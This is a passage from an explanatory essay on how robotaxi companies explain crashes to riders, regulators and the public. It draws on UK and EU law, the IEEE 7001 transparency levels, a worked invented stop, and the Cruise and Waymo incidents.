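Britain has gone further in making it a crime to mislead the authorities about safety. Under section 24 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company that is or wants to be a regulated body commits an offence if it gives the government information that is "false or misleading" in a way relevant to the safety of its automated vehicles. The section also covers withheld information. Section 25 creates a more serious offence when someone dies or is seriously injured and proper information would have revealed the danger.

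These offences are not yet in force. The published text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks section 24 as "prospective". The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations the system needs.

The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, which the government will use to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. In June 2026, the government published a draft for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). It had earlier considered making explainability one of the principles but decided that it did not need to be a separate one, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

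The draft principles deal with behaviour instead. The law firm Burges Salmon lists several, including that vehicles should behave predictably, interact safely with other road users and emergency services, and drive themselves only within their design limits. This focus makes some sense, because pedestrians benefit more from a car that behaves predictably than from one that behaves strangely and can explain it. But a regulator will still need to know why a car behaved unpredictably. The government's longer consultation document, *Automated Vehicles*, suggests that the regulator might also use the principles to decide whether to investigate an incident. Parliament should receive the final statement in 2027.

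### How far the GDPR and the AI Act reach

People often cite the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as a source of a "right to explanation". According to Omeiza and colleagues, the law requires companies to give people meaningful information, in clear language, about the logic of certain decisions based on their data. The researchers argue that self-driving cars should not be exempt, because a car's movements reveal where its passengers go and when.

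The GDPR therefore covers trip records, but it does not follow that the law requires an explanation for braking. Its rules on automated decisions apply to decisions about a person that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a robotaxi company's software banned a customer because of an automated score, the customer would have a strong claim to know how the score worked. Stopping for a pedestrian is not a decision about the pedestrian in this sense, although a lawyer might argue otherwise after an injury. The pedestrian probably has a better claim to a copy of any video in which they can be identified.

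The EU's AI Act leaves vehicles that need type approval largely to vehicle law. Only a few of its articles apply to them directly, and these mainly require the European Commission to take the Act's strict requirements for "high-risk" AI, including record-keeping and human oversight, into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions covers a list of uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not a car's choice of path.

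Vehicle law therefore matters more. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to provide documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users. These documents are again a safety case written for an authority.

### IEEE 7001 and its five audiences

Omeiza and colleagues knew of no explainability standard for self-driving cars when they wrote their survey in 2021. In December of that year, the engineering association IEEE approved IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard for the transparency of autonomous systems in general, from vacuum cleaners to cars.

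The standard defines transparency in a way that comes close to the tests for a good explanation. The information has to be honest, bear on the causes of what the system did, and reach people in a form that means something to them. It then sets levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five audiences:

- users
- the general public and bystanders
- agencies that certify safety
- incident investigators
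- expert advisers in legal or administrative proceedings

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who helped write the standard, describe the levels in *IEEE P7001: A Proposed Standard on Transparency*. For users, level 1 is a written guide to how the system behaves, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, users can ask why the system did what it just did and get a short answer at once. At level 4, they can also ask what it would do in another situation. At level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts to the user's needs. For investigators, the levels depend on what the system records and how easily they can interpret it.

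A robotaxi could therefore score high for one audience and low for another. Waymo's voice assistant has no driving data, so it could not bring the car to level 3 for riders, even if the car's records would satisfy an investigator. Scoring each audience separately is the standard's main advantage over a single score for "explainability".

Under IEEE 7001, a developer, buyer or regulator chooses the levels of transparency a robotaxi should meet, and someone then assesses whether it meets them. The levels describe what information is available, not what people learn from it, so a car could answer every question and still leave its riders confused. The standard would be most useful as a checklist in a contract or permit. For example, a city could require level 3 for riders and test their comprehension separately.

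### Three accounts of the same stop

Suppose the pedestrian in the invented scene complains to the city that the car came too close, and a regulator asks the company what happened. The rider, the investigator and the public need different accounts of the same stop.

The rider's can be short: "Stopping because someone is crossing."

The investigator's account has to separate what the records show from what the engineers concluded, and include what nobody yet knows. The test results below are invented, like the rest of the scene.

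| Part of the account | Entry |
|---|---|
| Before the event | The car was travelling at 8 m/s in automated mode. The light 60 m ahead was green. A parked van hid part of the road. |
| Detection | The perception system detected a person 18 m ahead and scored them 0.72 for "pedestrian", 0.25 for "cyclist" and 0.03 for "other". |
| Action | The planner chose a stop at about 2.1 m/s². The car came to rest after 3.75 seconds, 3 m short of the person. |
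| Cause | In 100 reruns of the recorded scene, the planner stopped every time. In 100 reruns with the person deleted, it never stopped. |
| Certainty | High that the person caused the stop. Not assessed for other streets. |
| Not established | Whether the car should have slowed earlier because of the hidden ground behind the van. |
| After the stop | The car stayed still until the person reached the kerb, then drove on. No contact. |
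| Data supplied | Camera and lidar recordings, object list, planner log and software version. |

If something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. The planner never stopped in the 100 reruns without the person, so it would probably stop less than 3% of the time in that case. This limit covers only the planner's random variation in this one scene and doesn't account for anything missing from the recording.

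The company's public statement could read: "One of our cars stopped about 3 metres from a person who stepped out from behind a parked van. Nobody was hurt. Our records show that the car braked because it detected the person. We are still checking whether it should have approached the van more slowly, and we will publish the answer." The statement leaves out the class scores, which would mean little to most readers, but includes the open question about the car's speed, which is probably what the pedestrian is complaining about.

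Members of the public cannot rerun the planner, so they have to rely on someone who can. A statement about the car's driving would be more credible if the regulator confirmed that it matched the records.

A regulator might also ask whether the same thing happens elsewhere, and the company can't answer that by explaining a single stop. Suppose it searches its records and finds 4,000 occasions when its cars passed a parked van that hid the ground behind it, including 12 when a car had to brake hard. The rate is 0.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.15% to 0.5% because there are so few cases of hard braking. The regulator can then compare that rate with the rate after a software update, or with the rate for careful human drivers if anyone has measured it.

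### What Cruise left out

The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows how a true account can mislead. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to about 7 mph.

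Cruise's first public statement described the human driver's collision and said that its own car had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact". This was true, but the statement left out that the car then dragged the pedestrian.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles met with Cruise the next day. In its order later suspending Cruise's driverless permits, the department wrote that the video Cruise showed at the meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise had not disclosed any further movement. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the whole video.

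Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show regulators the full video but had internet connection problems. Although many employees knew about the dragging by then, the staff had not described it aloud because they wanted the video to show it. Even in this more favorable version, Cruise relied on officials to notice the most important fact in a faltering video. Regulators can use video to check a company's account, but the company still needs to state what happened.

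NHTSA found that two of Cruise's written reports under the crash-reporting order also omitted the dragging, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine as part of a deal to defer prosecution. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month. The omission was not the only reason, because Cruise had other difficulties by then.

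Cruise's recall notice of November 2023, which covered 950 vehicles, explains the second movement. The software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, and the car was programmed to pull out of traffic after some collisions instead of staying where it was. So "the car pulled over because its software misread the collision as a side impact" would have been a faithful explanation. A regulator could have acted on it, since every car with the same software had the same fault.

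The original account would have passed the checks for correctness and faithfulness. A woman did land in front of the car, and the car did brake because of her. Those checks compare a stated reason with the action it explains, so they can't detect an action that the account leaves out. Lewis lists saying too little as a fault in explanations, and it is the fault that matters most when the listener has no other source.

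A company can guard against omissions by deciding where its account of a crash will start and end before anyone writes it. The account should run from before the hazard appeared until the car was at rest and a person had taken charge of the scene. The writer should also ask whether any fact left out would change the listener's decision. The dragging was plainly such a fact, because the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, after learning about it.

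### Questions to Waymo about school buses and a child

Waymo has had to answer questions about its fleet and about a single crash. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. Waymo said that the bus had partly blocked a driveway the car was leaving, and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign from there.

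This is a reasonable explanation of one incident. It became much less useful when the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, because a driveway and a bad viewing angle were unlikely to account for all of them. In December, NHTSA sent Waymo a list of detailed questions, and Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to update their software. The agency's recall query of November 2026 concerns the same problem and examines whether the earlier recall was adequate, so Waymo now has to explain both why its cars passed buses and why its repair should have stopped them.

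The single crash closely resembles the invented scene. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

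If the model is right, the difference in speed matters, because a moving car's energy depends on the square of its speed. At 6 mph, a car has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph. But NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. A comparison that puts a human driver in the same situation cannot show whether a careful driver would already have been going slower.

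Waymo was explaining why its car hit the child at 6 mph instead of 14, but the regulator wanted to know why the car was travelling at 17 mph instead of, perhaps, 10. A correct answer to the first question could leave the second unanswered, so a company should find out which comparison the regulator has in mind before answering.

### What the public wants to know

Most people can't compare a company's account of its driverless cars with their own experience. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, only 5% had ridden in one. The rest depend on what they see on the street, in the news or in advertising.

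*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025) reviews research on how information about self-driving cars affects trust. It cites one study that suggests misinformation may be the largest cause of distrust, and another that links distrust to negative coverage of accidents. Exaggerated marketing, by contrast, leads people to expect too much. An accurate public explanation could correct both errors, though it would have to reach people who have already seen the coverage or the marketing.

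Surveys show strong support for disclosure to regulators. In January 2026, 89% of Americans told Consumer Reports that companies should have to report collisions and other safety incidents involving their self-driving cars. Such a requirement would be broader than the current US order, which covers only crashes. In a December 2024 survey, 52% wanted their local government to keep the power to decide whether and how such cars may use local roads, and 21% did not, according to Consumer Reports' *Letter to Senate Commerce Committee*.

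These answers are about who should receive information and who should decide, so they are weak evidence of what people want to hear. Someone who wants companies to report every collision might also want to know why each one happened, or might be content for an expert to check. People can also easily agree that companies should report crashes when the question mentions no cost. The small study by Molaei and colleagues offers a better clue, since its participants wanted to know after a crash whether anyone was hurt and whether the car could continue. Researchers could usefully survey people by showing them several public statements about the same incident and asking what was missing.

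### Safety statistics or explanations

Some people would argue that the public needs statistics more than explanations. A pedestrian who never rides in a robotaxi mainly needs to know how likely one is to hit them. Crash rates also account for driving without crashes, while an explanation of one crash can be vivid but unrepresentative, and a company can choose which incidents to explain well.

A city council can learn more about the overall risk of self-driving cars from crash statistics than from an explanation of any single stop. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) estimated that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Some of the researchers worked for Waymo, but they used crash reports that the company must file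 by law.

Death rates are harder to measure because deaths are rare. The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same rule as for the planner reruns, a fleet would need to drive about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A company may update its software many times over that distance, so some of the miles would have been driven by versions no longer in use.

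Official crash counts also have problems. NHTSA warns that several reports of one crash can lead to duplicates, and notes that companies used to classify some driver-assistance systems as self-driving, and vice versa. The crash reports don't include miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

A low average crash rate can also hide a particular danger. A fleet with far fewer crashes than human drivers could still pass stopped school buses, and its crash rate would not change as long as no child was in the way. Parents in Austin would still reasonably want to know about the buses.

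A new fault can also take a long time to show up in crash statistics. Suppose a fleet has had 80 serious crashes in 100 million miles, and then one of its cars drags a pedestrian. The rate rises only from 0.80 to 0.81 per million miles. But an explanation of the crash might reveal that every car in the fleet would do the same after a similar collision, because robotaxis, unlike human drivers, share their software. Crash rates should count for more than any explanation in deciding whether to allow a fleet at all, but the cause of a single crash can matter more than the overall rate in deciding whether to take the fleet off the road immediately.
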